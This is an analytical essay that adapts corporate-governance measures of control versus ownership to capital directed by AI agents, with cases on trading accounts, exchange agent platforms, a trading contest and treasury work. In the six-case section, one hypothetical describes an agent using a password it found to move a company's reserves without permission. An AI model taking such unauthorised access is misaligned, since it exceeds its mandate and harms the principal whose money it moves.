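# Control rights over capital held by AI agents that own no equity

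## Ownership, control and the gap between them

A control right is a power to decide what happens to an asset, including whether to use, spend, invest or lend it and, for shares, how to vote them. A cash-flow right is a claim on the asset's income or sale price. The same person usually holds both, as when the owner of a house chooses the tenant and keeps the rent. Different people can also hold them, and economists have studied how this happens in companies for almost a century. AI agents, which are software systems that choose and take actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions, have added a new case. They now trade securities, pay suppliers, move company cash, assess loan applications and help to vote shares, and an agent may control a good deal of capital this way even though all of it belongs to people and firms.

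Nobody seems to publish a figure for how much capital AI systems direct in this way, and there is no standard definition of what the figure would count. The quantity could be called the AI-direction wedge, defined as the share of capital that AI directs minus the share of cash-flow rights that AI holds. The name and the measure are proposals, but the idea of a wedge is much older and comes from research on how shareholders control companies.

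### One share, two rights

Someone who owns one of a company's hundred ordinary shares has a cash-flow right to a hundredth of any dividend, and to a hundredth of whatever remains if the company sells everything and pays its debts. The shareholder also has a weak control right, which is one vote in a hundred when shareholders elect directors or decide on a merger. Someone with 51 of the shares receives 51% of the dividends but wins every vote that a simple majority settles. Control is therefore not proportional to share ownership even when votes and cash-flow rights are, because the fifty-first share adds far more control than the fiftieth.

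La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, credit the distinction between the two rights to a 1986 paper by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who were interested in who decides matters that a contract leaves open. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, had already observed that the rights separate in practice. He sorted the 200 largest American corporations by type of control, from complete ownership through majority control, control by a legal device and minority control to management control.

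A year later Gardiner Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, the book that made the separation famous. Their argument starts from the growth of companies with many thousands of shareholders, each holding a stake too small to justify the effort of following the business. In elections for directors, the typical small shareholder either ignored the proxy form, which authorises someone else to vote, or signed it and returned it to the management. The managers thereby chose, in effect, the directors who were supposed to supervise them. Berle and Means compared the share with a horse, which its owner has to feed and eventually bury. A shareholder has no such duties, but also has almost no say over the factory behind the share. *The Holdings of Officers and Directors* (1940), a study of the 200 largest non-financial corporations in the United States,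 similarly asked how management controls a large corporation when its own voting stock is "in no way sufficient" for the purpose, though the study counted only the stock.

Researchers still dispute how typical the manager-run company is. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer traced the owners of the twenty largest listed firms in each of 27 wealthy economies, mostly with data for 1995 and 1996. Only 36% of these firms had no shareholder who controlled more than 20% of the votes, and only 24% had none who controlled more than 10%. By the 20% cutoff, ownership was dispersed in all twenty British firms, sixteen of the twenty American firms and none of the Mexican firms. Families controlled 30% of the whole sample and states 18%. Cheffins and Bank (2011) report in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* that a series of papers has since questioned Berle and Means's account even for the United States,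 the country they had in mind.

These findings change the account of who holds control more than they challenge its separation from ownership. The controlling families that La Porta and colleagues found typically had power well in excess of their cash-flow rights, and in at least 69% of cases a family member also held a top post in the firm.

### Measuring the wedge

The wedge is the gap between a party's share of the control rights and its share of the cash-flow rights. The standard illustration is a pyramid, a chain of companies in which each holds a controlling stake in the next. Suppose an owner controls firm A with a 51% stake, and firm A controls firm B with a 51% stake. If B pays out $100 million in dividends, A receives $51 million, and if A passes all of that on, the owner receives about $26 million. The owner therefore controls B while holding a claim to only about 26% of its cash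 flows.

With 51% of A, the owner elects A's board, which decides how A votes its shares in B, and those shares carry any resolution at B that needs a simple majority. The owner therefore controls 51% of the votes in B with 26% of its cash flows, a wedge of 25 percentage points. Longer chains widen the wedge, because the cash-flow share at the bottom is the product of the stakes at each level, s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, point out that three levels at 50% leave the controller with 12.5%, and that a long enough chain can make the share arbitrarily small without any loss of control.

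Besides using pyramids, a company can issue classes of shares with different voting power. The Swedish engineering company ABB had about 24 million shares with a par value of 50 kronor and a tenth of a vote each, and about 67 million with a par value of 5 kronor and a full vote each. Someone who bought only the second kind could obtain 20% of the votes with 4.46% of the capital. Companies can also hold shares in each other. In the symmetrical case that Bebchuk and colleagues work through, a controller has a direct stake s in each of two companies, and each company owns a fraction h of the other. The controller commands s + h of the votes in each company but receives only s/(1 − h) of the cash flows. If s is 10% and h is 41%, the controller has 51% of the votes and about 17% of the cash flows.

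How to count votes down a chain is less obvious. La Porta and colleagues check that every link exceeds their cutoff, then credit the person at the top with the votes at the last link. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, build on this work but credit that person with votes equal to the smallest stake in the chain, which they call the weakest link. Both rules give 51% for the pyramid above, but they can differ when the links are uneven. In Claessens and colleagues' example, a family owns 11% of one firm, which owns 21% of another. By the weakest link, the family controls 11% of the second firm and is entitled to about 2% of its cash flows. The last-link rule, with a 10% cutoff, would put the family's control at 21%.

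The table applies the measure to four holdings from the data of La Porta and colleagues, using the share of capital as a proxy for the share of cash flows. Each wedge is the share of control minus the share of capital. The Li family's share of capital in Hutchison Whampoa is its 35% of Cheung Kong multiplied by Cheung Kong's 43.9% of Hutchison Whampoa, and its share of control is the smaller of those two stakes (the weakest link).

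| Holder and company, mid-1990s | Share of votes | Share of cash flows | Wedge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates in Microsoft | 23.7% | 23.7% | 0 |
| Incentive, a holding company, in ABB | 32.8% | 24.3% | 8.5 |
| Li family in Hutchison Whampoa | 35.0% | 15.4% | 19.6 |
| Peter Munk in Horsham | 79.7% | 7.3% | 72.4 |

Munk's case also shows how the definition of control affects a company's classification. His holding company, Horsham, owned 16.3% of the mining company Barrick Gold, and he was chairman and chief executive of both. Through Horsham, he had a claim on about 1.2% of Barrick's cash flows. La Porta and colleagues write that he evidently controlled Barrick, but their 20% rule classes it as having no controlling owner because Horsham's stake was too small.

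More generally, a share of votes is not the same as control. A holder of 22% among scattered small shareholders may be much more powerful than a holder of 35% who faces several large and cohesive blocs (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Shareholder Voting Power*, 2026). In *Control Rights, Pyramids, and the Measurement of Ownership Concentration*, Edwards et al. (2009) used German data to compare how well several measures captured the effects of concentrated ownership on share values. The weakest-link rule did poorly, and measures that trace control through chains did no better than those based only on immediate owners. The rule is a convention, useful because anyone can apply it to public records. A measure of AI direction will also need conventions, and they will be open to the same kind of criticism.

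### People who direct money that is not theirs

Most control without ownership is much more ordinary than a pyramid. A hired chief executive decides on factories and acquisitions worth billions but may own very little of the stock. A trustee holds legal title to a family's investments and chooses among them, but the income goes to the beneficiaries. A pension fund hires an outside manager to pick securities for its portfolio, and the gains and losses belong to the fund, less the manager's fee.

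In each case a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf someone acts, has handed part of the control to a delegate under a mandate, which sets out what the delegate may do, with which assets, up to what limit and until when. A pension fund might allow its manager to buy any investment-grade bond, forbid shares, cap any single issuer at 5% of the portfolio and keep the right to end the arrangement at a month's notice. The manager makes the investment decisions within those limits.

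Control also divides into parts that different people can hold. Investment power is the power to buy or sell a security, and voting power is the power to vote it. Villalonga and Amit (2009) studied 515 large American corporations between 1994 and 2000 with data that separate the two. They distinguish six forms of shareholding, according to whether an investor holds the shares alone or with another and whether the investor has both powers, only investment power or only voting power. German banks offer a large-scale example of voting power on its own. La Porta and colleagues note that Deutsche Bank and others could vote the shares they kept in custody for brokerage clients, who owned the shares and took the dividends. Studies that count only the banks' own shareholdings miss this control, a limitation that La Porta and colleagues acknowledge in their own figures. Proxy advisers are further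 still from ownership, since they only recommend how investors should vote.

It is normal in law and business for a party to control capital it does not own, but AI agents are a new kind of delegate.

### What an AI agent can reach, and what it can own

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that take a general instruction and form and carry out a complex plan, which may include dealing with other parties. Their example, borrowed from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the product, supplier, price or advertising budget, so the agent has to choose them, and each choice commits some of the $100,000.

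An AI agent can commit capital because it has access to other systems. A chatbot that only recommends a product to its user commits none, even if it runs on the same model. A language model on its own produces text, but the software around it can turn some of that text into requests to other systems, such as a broker's order system or a bank's payment system. Those systems act only on requests that carry a valid credential. The credential may be an account login, a payment card, or a key, which is a long secret code that a program sends with each request. Inside a company, it is often a role, which is a set of permissions in the finance software like those of a junior treasurer.

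To let an agent trade through a brokerage account, a principal generally opens the account in her own name and deposits money. She then creates a key for the agent and sets its permissions, which might allow it to place orders but not withdraw cash. When the agent sends an order with the key, the broker checks the key and its permissions, then executes the trade. The shares, dividends, profits and losses all go to the principal's account, and nothing passes to the agent. If she cancels the key, the agent can no longer place orders.

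Whoever holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the tokens in it, whether or not the holder is a person. An AI agent with sole possession of a key would therefore control the tokens, but it would not legally own them. Ownership generally requires a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company or a state to which the law grants that standing, and AI systems generally lack it. Hadfield and Koh support this only indirectly, since they write about accountability rather than title. They observe that the infrastructure to identify and register AI agents is missing, and suggest that one option is to give agents legal personhood, so that they could sue and be sued. This would require new regimes under which agents have assets in their own name that a court could seize. The proposal would make little sense if agents could already own property.

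An AI agent that runs every part of a company's business still owns none of it, because the company owns the assets and the shareholders own the company. Fees do not give the agent a stake either. A human fund manager who takes a tenth of the profits acquires a small cash-flow right, but a fee for an AI agent's services goes to the firm that supplies the agent.

AI's share of cash-flow rights is therefore zero, so the wedge equals the share of capital that AI directs. That share is hard to measure. For Munk or the Li family, researchers could read both control and cash-flow rights from company reports, but no share register lists what an AI agent controls, because all of its control is delegated by a principal who can, at least on paper, take it back. (Whether people could still do so in practice after delegating a great deal is the subject of a literature on "gradual disempowerment".) The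 evidence is in mandates, permissions and logs, which describe very different powers. One agent pays invoices that a clerk has already approved. Another, with the same access to the same bank account, decides which suppliers to pay this week and which to pay later. A lending agent only makes recommendations, but the loan officer accepts nearly all of them. All three handle other people's capital, but counting every agent that does so would include nearly all financial software in use. A measure of AI control therefore has to specify which delegated powers count as control rights.

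## When a delegated power counts as a control right

An AI agent can trade in someone's brokerage account, but whether it controls any capital depends on what control means. Most economists who study ownership would say it doesn't, because the account's owner can take back the power to trade. But US securities law would treat a human in the agent's position as having power over the investments.

### The right to decide what the contract leaves out

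Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher then wants another print run, which the contract doesn't mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart define owning the press as holding this residual right.

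Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. If the contract doesn't specify how pure the coal must be, the mine's owner can supply high-ash coal and demand a high price for anything better. If the plant buys the mine, it can order the manager to dig low-ash coal and dismiss her if she refuses. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce the residual right to the power to exclude other people from the asset.

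A principal who gives an AI agent a key to her brokerage account keeps the residual right in all these versions. She can exclude the agent by cancelling the key, and she can decide anything the mandate doesn't cover. The agent has at most a specific, revocable right to buy and sell within limits.

By this standard, a hired chief executive doesn't have control either. Grossman and Hart accept this, and write that shareholders as a group have control and delegate it to the board. They want to explain why one firm buys another instead of signing a contract with it, so they need to know who is in the stronger position when the parties disagree about something the contract omits. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply the same framework to AI. The parties in their model are a headquarters and two local managers, such as the central office of a café chain and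 the managers of two cafés. AI can turn what the managers know about local tastes into data that headquarters can store and analyse, which strengthens the case for headquarters to own the assets. AI in this model therefore shifts control from some people to others, but is not a party that could hold it.

The residual right also only partly describes what happens when an AI agent meets a situation its instructions don't cover. In the printing example, a second run can't start until the owner of the press agrees to it, but an AI agent may simply choose something and carry on. The principal still has the right to decide, but she may not know there was a decision to make. A measure of who directs capital therefore has to record who makes the choices as well as who could step in and make them.

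### Proposing, approving, carrying out and checking

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide decisions into four steps: initiation (proposing a use of resources), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring the results and setting rewards). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". In many organisations, managers bear little of the financial result of their decisions. Fama and Jensen argue that these organisations survive partly because they give decision management and decision control to different people. In a large company, the executives propose and carry out plans, while the board approves the important ones and can dismiss the executives.

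By Fama and Jensen's argument, an AI agent's principal should keep ratification and monitoring, because the agent bears none of the financial result. A lending agent that drafts recommendations for a loan officer fits this pattern because it only initiates decisions. An agent that places orders without approval initiates, ratifies and implements each trade itself, leaving the principal only with monitoring. Her agreement to a mandate that allows any investment-grade bond doesn't ratify each trade in advance, because the agent still chooses which bond to buy.

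*Owners vs executives and decisions vs control* objects that "decision management" and "decision control" are undefined terms that don't describe what happens in organisations. Calling them undefined seems unfair, since Fama and Jensen list the steps that belong to each. The paper also argues that nobody can control a decision, only the implementation and outcomes of a plan. A principal whose agent trades without asking her is in a similar position, because she can look at the results but the agent never holds a trade for her approval.

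### Power over securities in US law

Securities law defines who has power over a share because people with large holdings must disclose them. Under Rule 13d-3 (eCFR, *Determination of beneficial owner*), the "beneficial owner" of a security includes anyone who has or shares voting power or investment power over it, directly or indirectly, through a contract, an understanding or any other relationship. Despite the name, this test doesn't depend on who receives the dividends or the sale price. A fund manager who can sell a client's shares is a beneficial owner of them even if every gain goes to the client.

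The rule also covers anyone who could obtain either power within sixty days by revoking a trust or a discretionary account (one in which a manager trades without asking the client). The manager and a client who can dismiss him within that time may therefore both be beneficial owners of the same shares.

Section 3(a)(35) of the Securities Exchange Act defines "investment discretion", which also helps determine who must file Form 13F, a quarterly list of holdings. According to the text on govinfo, a person with authority to decide what an account buys and sells exercises investment discretion over it. The definition also covers a person who makes those decisions "even though some other person may have responsibility" for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission can extend it by rule to other kinds of influence. An AI agent inside a fund company could easily make decisions for which a portfolio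 manager is responsible.

Private contracts use similar language. A court opinion on FindLaw describes a 2012 agreement under which a management company made all the investment decisions for three funds and had exclusive "control and discretion" over buying and selling their securities.

The rule and the statute both refer to a "person", so an AI agent presumably cannot be a beneficial owner or exercise investment discretion in the legal sense. A regulator would look for a person or firm behind it. But the same functional test can help classify what an agent does, because it depends on who can sell or vote the shares and who chooses which to sell, regardless of who receives the proceeds.

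### Who may let an agent into an account

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an AI agent may operate an account on a digital platform. They define a delegation right as the account holder's right to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She can revoke the proxy's authority at any time, and the account stays in her name. The proxy can't do anything she couldn't do herself, so the right concerns only how she uses the account. For instance, a customer of an online shop may search and buy by hand, but the shop may object when her software does the same. Automated use can bypass the shop's advertising and weaken the signals the shop uses to detect fraud. Zhang and Xu treat the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity as a typical case.

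In Zhang and Xu's model, the residual authority is the power to decide whether a person has to operate the account by hand. If the platform has this authority, it can block an agent after the user and the agent's developer have invested in adapting to the platform. Expecting this, they invest too little. If the user has the authority, the user and developer invest more, but the developer spends too little on safety because it doesn't bear all the harm that an unsafe agent does to other people. Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. The platform would have to admit agents that meet standards for authorisation, auditing and security, and could refuse the rest. They illustrate the comparison with simulations, which they do not present as estimates of any real dispute.

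The agent has no residual authority under either of the two simple arrangements or under certification. Zhang and Xu describe its authority as "derivative" of the user's, and certification limits the platform's right to refuse the agent but not the user's right to dismiss it. A trading agent may likewise depend on both the client and the broker, since either can cut off its access. The agent may still decide what an account buys, even though others decide whether it may operate the account. Once the shop has let the agent in, the agent may choose the product, the seller and the price.

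### A working definition

These accounts supply the parts of a test for AI agents, though none of them states one. The following definition is a proposal. An AI agent holds a control right over capital if a principal has delegated to it a power that meets four conditions:

1. The power covers an identified pool of assets, or an identified decision about assets.
2. The agent has discretion, which means that the mandate leaves it free to choose between materially different outcomes.
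3. The agent's choice takes effect without anyone deciding the matter afresh.
4. The power persists until someone revokes it or the mandate expires, and the principal doesn't have to renew it for each use.

Capital over which an AI agent holds such a right is AI-directed capital.

The condition about identified assets exists because a right of control must be over something. Rule 13d-3 applies to a security, section 3(a)(35) applies to an account, and a measure in dollars needs an amount. Without the condition, an AI system that wrote popular market commentary might count as controlling all its readers' savings. The commentary could move more money than a trading agent does, but that would be influence rather than control, with no definite sum to record. When no money moves, an identified decision is enough, as when an agent chooses how to vote 10,000 shares.

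An agent has discretion when it makes a choice rather than working out the consequences of someone else's. One test is whether a competent person with the mandate and the relevant facts could determine what the agent will do without consulting it. If so, the choice belongs to whoever set the terms, however long the calculation takes. A language model can have discretion even though it is also a calculation, and gives the same output for the same input when there is no random element, because nobody chose that output when they trained the model. A mandate to buy whatever the model picks leaves the choice open, just as a mandate to buy whatever Ms Jones picks would leave it to her discretion. The word "materially" needs a threshold, such as a difference of 1% in the value of the pool. Any threshold would be a convention, like the 20% cutoff for voting control, and a careful study would try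 several.

The condition about fresh decisions corresponds to Fama and Jensen's ratification step. If a person has to consider each proposal and can turn it down, the person decides and the agent advises. A broker's system that rejects an order for lack of funds doesn't make a fresh decision, because it checks whether the account can pay, not whether the purchase is wise. An opportunity to object isn't a fresh decision either. If the principal is sent a message giving her an hour to cancel an order and she sleeps through it, the order goes through on the agent's choice alone. A required approval that has become a formality is harder to classify, because the person may keep formal authority (the recognised right to decide) while real authority (effective control over the decision) passes to the agent.

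The persistence condition matters because the wedge describes how much capital AI directs at a particular date. If a principal lets an agent choose one investment for $20,000 by Friday, the agent holds a control right until it buys or the deadline passes. An agent that needs new permission for every purchase has no standing power. Persistence is probably the least necessary condition, and someone measuring how much money AI agents spend in a year could drop it.

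A delegated power can count as a control right even if the agent has never used it. Similarly, under a US banking regulation on fiduciary accounts, described in LegalFix's *When do I have investment discretion?*, an institution with authority over an account's investments has investment discretion whether or not it has used that authority.

### Objections to the definition

Here, a "right" is a power that a principal has granted, and an agent "holds" it if the agent makes the choice. The agent cannot enforce anything against anyone. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents mostly don't qualify as agents under US agency law, where a principal indicates that someone is to act for her, that person consents, and she keeps a right of control. They add that liability can't deter an AI agent, which has no assets or reputation to lose. All of this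 may be true without affecting the definition. Readers who object that software cannot hold rights could say "delegated power" instead, and every figure would stay the same.

Cheong and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the software around it, and the user, so the choice might belong to one of them. They cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If a developer instructs a trading agent to buy the developer's own fund, the developer has made that decision, and a record of control should show this. In other cases the companies shape the model's general tendencies without knowing anything about the account or the trade, much as a business school shapes a future fund manager. Since none of them chose the outcome,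 it makes sense to attribute the discretion to the agent.

A revocable power can still be a control right, although the work of Grossman, Hart and Moore implies otherwise. Fama and Jensen note that investors in a mutual fund can redeem their shares on demand, and that a withdrawal "deprives management of control over assets", which means that management had control before the withdrawal. The banking regulation explicitly treats both the person who delegates investment discretion and the delegate as having it. If revocability ruled out control, fund managers and most chief executives would control nothing, and little would remain of the separation of ownership and control that Berle and Means described.

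Revocation comes too late for some decisions. A principal who cancels the agent's key in the evening can't undo a sale the agent made that morning. How quickly she can intervene affects how strong the agent's control is, so a record should include it. Because she and the agent both control the same capital, shares of control need not add up to 100%.

An AI agent can hold a control right even when it is carrying out its principal's wishes. As Cheong and colleagues put it, the human specifies the ends and the system chooses the means. With capital, a great deal depends on the means. An agent told to grow someone's savings without taking big risks could buy short-term government bonds or large-company shares, and after a 30% fall in share prices the two portfolios would have very different values. Where the principal's wishes settle the outcome, the agent has no discretion and so falls outside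 the definition. But an agent that has discretion and always chooses what its principal would have chosen still has the control right, as a perfectly loyal human manager would, because control is a power to choose and doesn't depend on the two disagreeing.

### Six cases

The table applies the four conditions to six arrangements, assuming that no person approves individual transactions except in the case of the wallet.

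| Arrangement | Identified assets | Discretion | No fresh decision | Persistence | Does the software hold a control right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Index-tracking rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robo-adviser's rebalancing formula | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language-model agent with a brokerage account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One of three keys to a shared wallet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, but it shares a power |
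| Access that nobody granted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until someone stops it | No, it has power without right |

A limit order is an instruction to trade at a stated price or better, such as "buy 100 shares at $50 or less". Nobody knows whether or when the purchase will happen, but the customer has already chosen the share, the quantity and the highest price. Software that spreads a large order over a day has some freedom over timing, and whether this counts as discretion depends on the threshold for a material difference.

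An index-tracking fund holds shares in the proportions that an index sets, so software that only buys in those proportions has no discretion. The discretion belongs to the people who write the index's rules or select its members. If an AI system took over that job, it might well meet all four conditions for any fund whose mandate required it to follow the index automatically.

A robo-adviser is an online service that invests clients' money automatically. Suppose its formula keeps a client's account at 60% shares and 40% bonds, and rebalances whenever shares exceed 65%. The account starts with $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares then rise by 30% to $78,000, or about 66% of the $118,000 total. The formula sells $7,200 of shares and buys bonds, which returns shares to 60%, or $70,800. Anyone with the formula and the prices would get the same answer, so the people who chose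 the formula made the decision. If the firm replaced the formula with an AI agent that set each client's mix of assets as it saw fit, the agent would have discretion, even though the client might notice no change.

A language-model agent meets all four conditions if it has a key to trade in a $50,000 account, is told to seek steady growth, and doesn't have to ask before each order. It has investment power but not voting power, unless the key also lets it vote the shares. If the owner has to consider and confirm every order, the agent is only an adviser. If she confirms only orders above $5,000, the pool is still $50,000, because the agent could replace the whole portfolio through smaller orders. A cap on the total it may trade over the life of the mandate would reduce the pool.

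The shared wallet holds cryptocurrency and requires two of three keys for a payment. The agent has one key and two employees have one each, so an employee has to decide on each payment the agent proposes. Rule 13d-3 covers people who share a power, so it would probably apply to a person who held the agent's key if the assets were securities. It seems better to record this shared power separately, since it would be misleading to say that the agent directs a share of money it can't spend without an employee. The Shapley value, which Hart and Moore use to split gains between parties, would put that share at one third. It averages what each party adds to a group over every order in which the group could form. The second signature makes a payment possible, and each key comes second in two of the six possible orders.

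If one signature were enough, the agent could spend the whole balance by itself. If the wallet required all three, the agent could block any payment but could not make one alone. If another AI agent held the second key, the two could make payments without any person's agreement, so the wallet would count as AI-directed as long as their mandates let them choose the payments.

In the last case, an agent whose job is to pay approved invoices finds the password to the company's reserve account in a shared file and uses it to move money. The agent has effective power over the reserves until someone notices, but no principal delegated that power. Grossman and Hart similarly exclude from an owner's rights whatever another party has taken by force. Counting such cases as AI-directed capital would make a security failure look like a decision to delegate, so they belong in a separate count. If an outsider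 has taken over the agent and tells it where to send the money, the outsider, not the agent, directs the capital.

Less dramatic versions of this problem may be common. A principal might forbid an agent to trade options but give it a key that permits such trades, perhaps because the broker offers no narrower setting. The agent then has the power to trade options but not the right, because its control right extends only as far as the mandate.

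## Trading, treasury and spending authority

An agent's control over capital depends partly on its mandate and partly on the settings of the account it uses. Agents that trade, manage a company's cash or shop differ a good deal in both, and in how much money they can access.

### What to buy and how to buy it

Trading starts with an investment decision about what to buy or sell and how much. Execution is then choosing when to send the orders, to which market, and how to split them. At a large fund, a portfolio manager usually makes the investment decision and passes it to a trader, who may use an algorithm to execute it. European transaction reports identify the person or algorithm responsible for each step.

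Suppose a manager decides to put $5 million into one company, and an algorithm buys the 100,000 shares over a day at around $50 each. The algorithm affects only how much the fund pays for the shares the manager chose. Good timing might save ten cents a share over bad timing, or $10,000 in total, which is 0.2% of the order. If the manager had chosen another company or government bonds instead, the fund might be $1.5 million better or worse off a year later.

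With a threshold of 1% for a material difference, this algorithm has no discretion and so no control right. But some orders leave much more discretion. If an owner tells an agent to sell her cryptocurrency sometime this month, the agent decides how long she stays exposed to the price, which could fall by a third while the agent waits. The timing is an investment decision, even if everyone involved calls the agent an execution tool.

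Users of retail trading agents can delegate both the investment decision and its execution. They can describe a strategy in plain language and leave the research, position sizes and orders to the agent (The Block, *Binance Intelligence*, 2026). A user who asks an agent to buy $500 of bitcoin whenever the price falls 5% in a day has made the investment decision herself, but one who asks for a strategy that will do well this year has left it to the agent. The second kind of request seems to be common. According to figures from the crypto exchange Binance, more than half of the prompts to its AI Pro product in the week to 19 October 2026 asked the agent to build and run a strategy rather than recommend a trade.

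### A trading agent's subaccount

In August 2026, Binance launched Agent OS, a platform that connects AI applications to its exchange. According to Binance (2026), a user connects an application such as ChatGPT or Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. She can then set the agent's permissions and assign it to its own subaccount, which separates the money it trades from the rest of her funds. The agent can place trades in the subaccount. It can also see the balance of her main account, but seeing a balance is not a control right. She can revoke the agent's access at any time.

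Binance blocks withdrawals from these subaccounts by default, according to Cadena 3's *Binance permite a agentes de IA operar*, which cites a TechCrunch interview with Jeff Li, the exchange's vice-president of product. The user can limit the agent to certain activities, such as futures or spot trading (buying and selling the coins themselves). She also chooses whether the agent needs her approval for each order, which determines whether it has a control right or is only an adviser.

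Binance sets no separate limit on how much an agent may trade or lose, so the effective limit is the amount the user moves into the subaccount. If a user with $50,000 at the exchange transfers $5,000, the agent can trade only that $5,000. Blocking withdrawals stops the agent from sending this money to an outside address, but the agent can still lose it to a counterparty in a bad trade. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, describes the lack of built-in loss limits as a danger to users. Bybit, another exchange, lets owners cap the assets an agent holds and the leverage it uses.

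A loss limit would protect the user without reducing the capital the agent directs. If trading stopped after a 20% loss, she could lose about $1,000, but until then the agent would still direct the whole $5,000.

Futures make it harder to state how much capital an agent controls. A future is a contract whose value follows the price of an asset, and a trader has to deposit only part of the amount at stake. With $5,000 and tenfold leverage, an agent could take a $50,000 position in bitcoin, and a 10% move against it would wipe out the deposit. It seems best to count the $5,000 the user handed over and record the $50,000 exposure separately. Otherwise the account would appear to hold ten times as much capital as it does.

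The sum also applies to a particular date. If the user refills the subaccount to $5,000 every month and the agent loses everything each time, she loses $60,000 in a year, although the agent never directed more than $5,000 at once. Trading volume is even less informative. An agent that buys and sells with the same $5,000 twenty times in a week adds $200,000 to the exchange's volume. According to the Binance figures in The Block, automated trades made up 3.14% of the exchange's volume in the week to 19 October, but that doesn't measure the share of customers' money that agents direct. Some automated trades may also come from programs that follow fixed rules.

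Coinbase, Kraken and OKX offer similar connections for agents, so a measure of AI direction could draw on records from several exchanges. But those records would not show whether an agent chose to buy bitcoin or the user told it to. Binance, for example, can monitor an agent's orders but not its reasoning, which takes place inside the user's AI application.

### The same instructions, six results

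In autumn 2025 the research lab Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded with real money. Nof1 gave each model $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, with no human intervention, according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models had only numerical data. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that they all received the same prompts and traded for just over two weeks.

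The table gives the final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. The sources disagree slightly about the worst result, which Protos reports as a loss of 63%.

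These results are weak evidence of which model trades best, since two weeks is a short period and luck matters. Nof1 held another season later that year with newer models, and a version of Grok won with an average gain of 12% over four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025).

The contest is better evidence about discretion. The models started with the same money and prompts, yet the best finished with $8,105 more than the worst, so Nof1's instructions left room for materially different outcomes. Six programs trading at random might have produced a similar spread, so the spread alone doesn't show that the models were making choices. But their trading styles also differed. Protos reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more than the others, and that Claude rarely did. Nof1 owned all the money and bore all the losses,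 so the wedge for each account was the whole balance.

### Looking after a company's cash

A company's treasury staff make sure it can pay its bills, and they invest the cash it doesn't need yet. To delegate some of this work, the company would typically give an agent a role in its treasury software or at its bank. An investment policy would list what the agent may buy and how much it may put in any one place. The company could end the arrangement by removing the role. Treasury mandates are often narrow, and it is unclear how few options an agent can have before it no longer has discretion.

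The simplest treasury task is a sweep, which moves spare cash out of the account that pays the bills. If the rule is to leave $2 million there each evening and the balance is $3.4 million, the software moves $1.4 million. Like a robo-adviser's rebalancing formula, the software has no discretion. An AI agent might instead forecast the coming week's payments and choose how much to leave. At an interest rate of 4%, leaving an unnecessary $1 million in the account for a week would cost about $770, far below a 1% threshold. But leaving too little could leave the company unable to pay its staff on time. A threshold based only on the value of the cash doesn't capture that difference, so researchers should also consider the consequences of a shortfall.

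An agent might also choose where to invest the company's spare cash. Its discretion depends on how much the possible outcomes differ, so a choice between two funds can leave it more discretion than a choice among fifty. Suppose it has $10 million and can choose among three money-market funds, which hold very short-term debt, with yields of 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.2%. Over three months, its choice would normally change the return by at most $5,000, or 0.05%, so it has almost no discretion. Adding forty similar funds would change very little, but adding one bond fund that loses 6% when interest rates rise by one percentage point would expose the company to a possible loss of $600,000.

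That distance depends on the market conditions assumed. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, an American money-market fund, held debt of the failed bank Lehman Brothers and cut the value of its shares from a dollar to 97 cents. Two funds that had looked almost identical in August turned out to differ materially. A measure of discretion would therefore need to specify how bad a market it assumes, perhaps the worst quarter of the past twenty years, and what period it covers. A yield gap of 0.2 percentage points a year comes to about 2% over a decade, but most companies would review the choice long before then.

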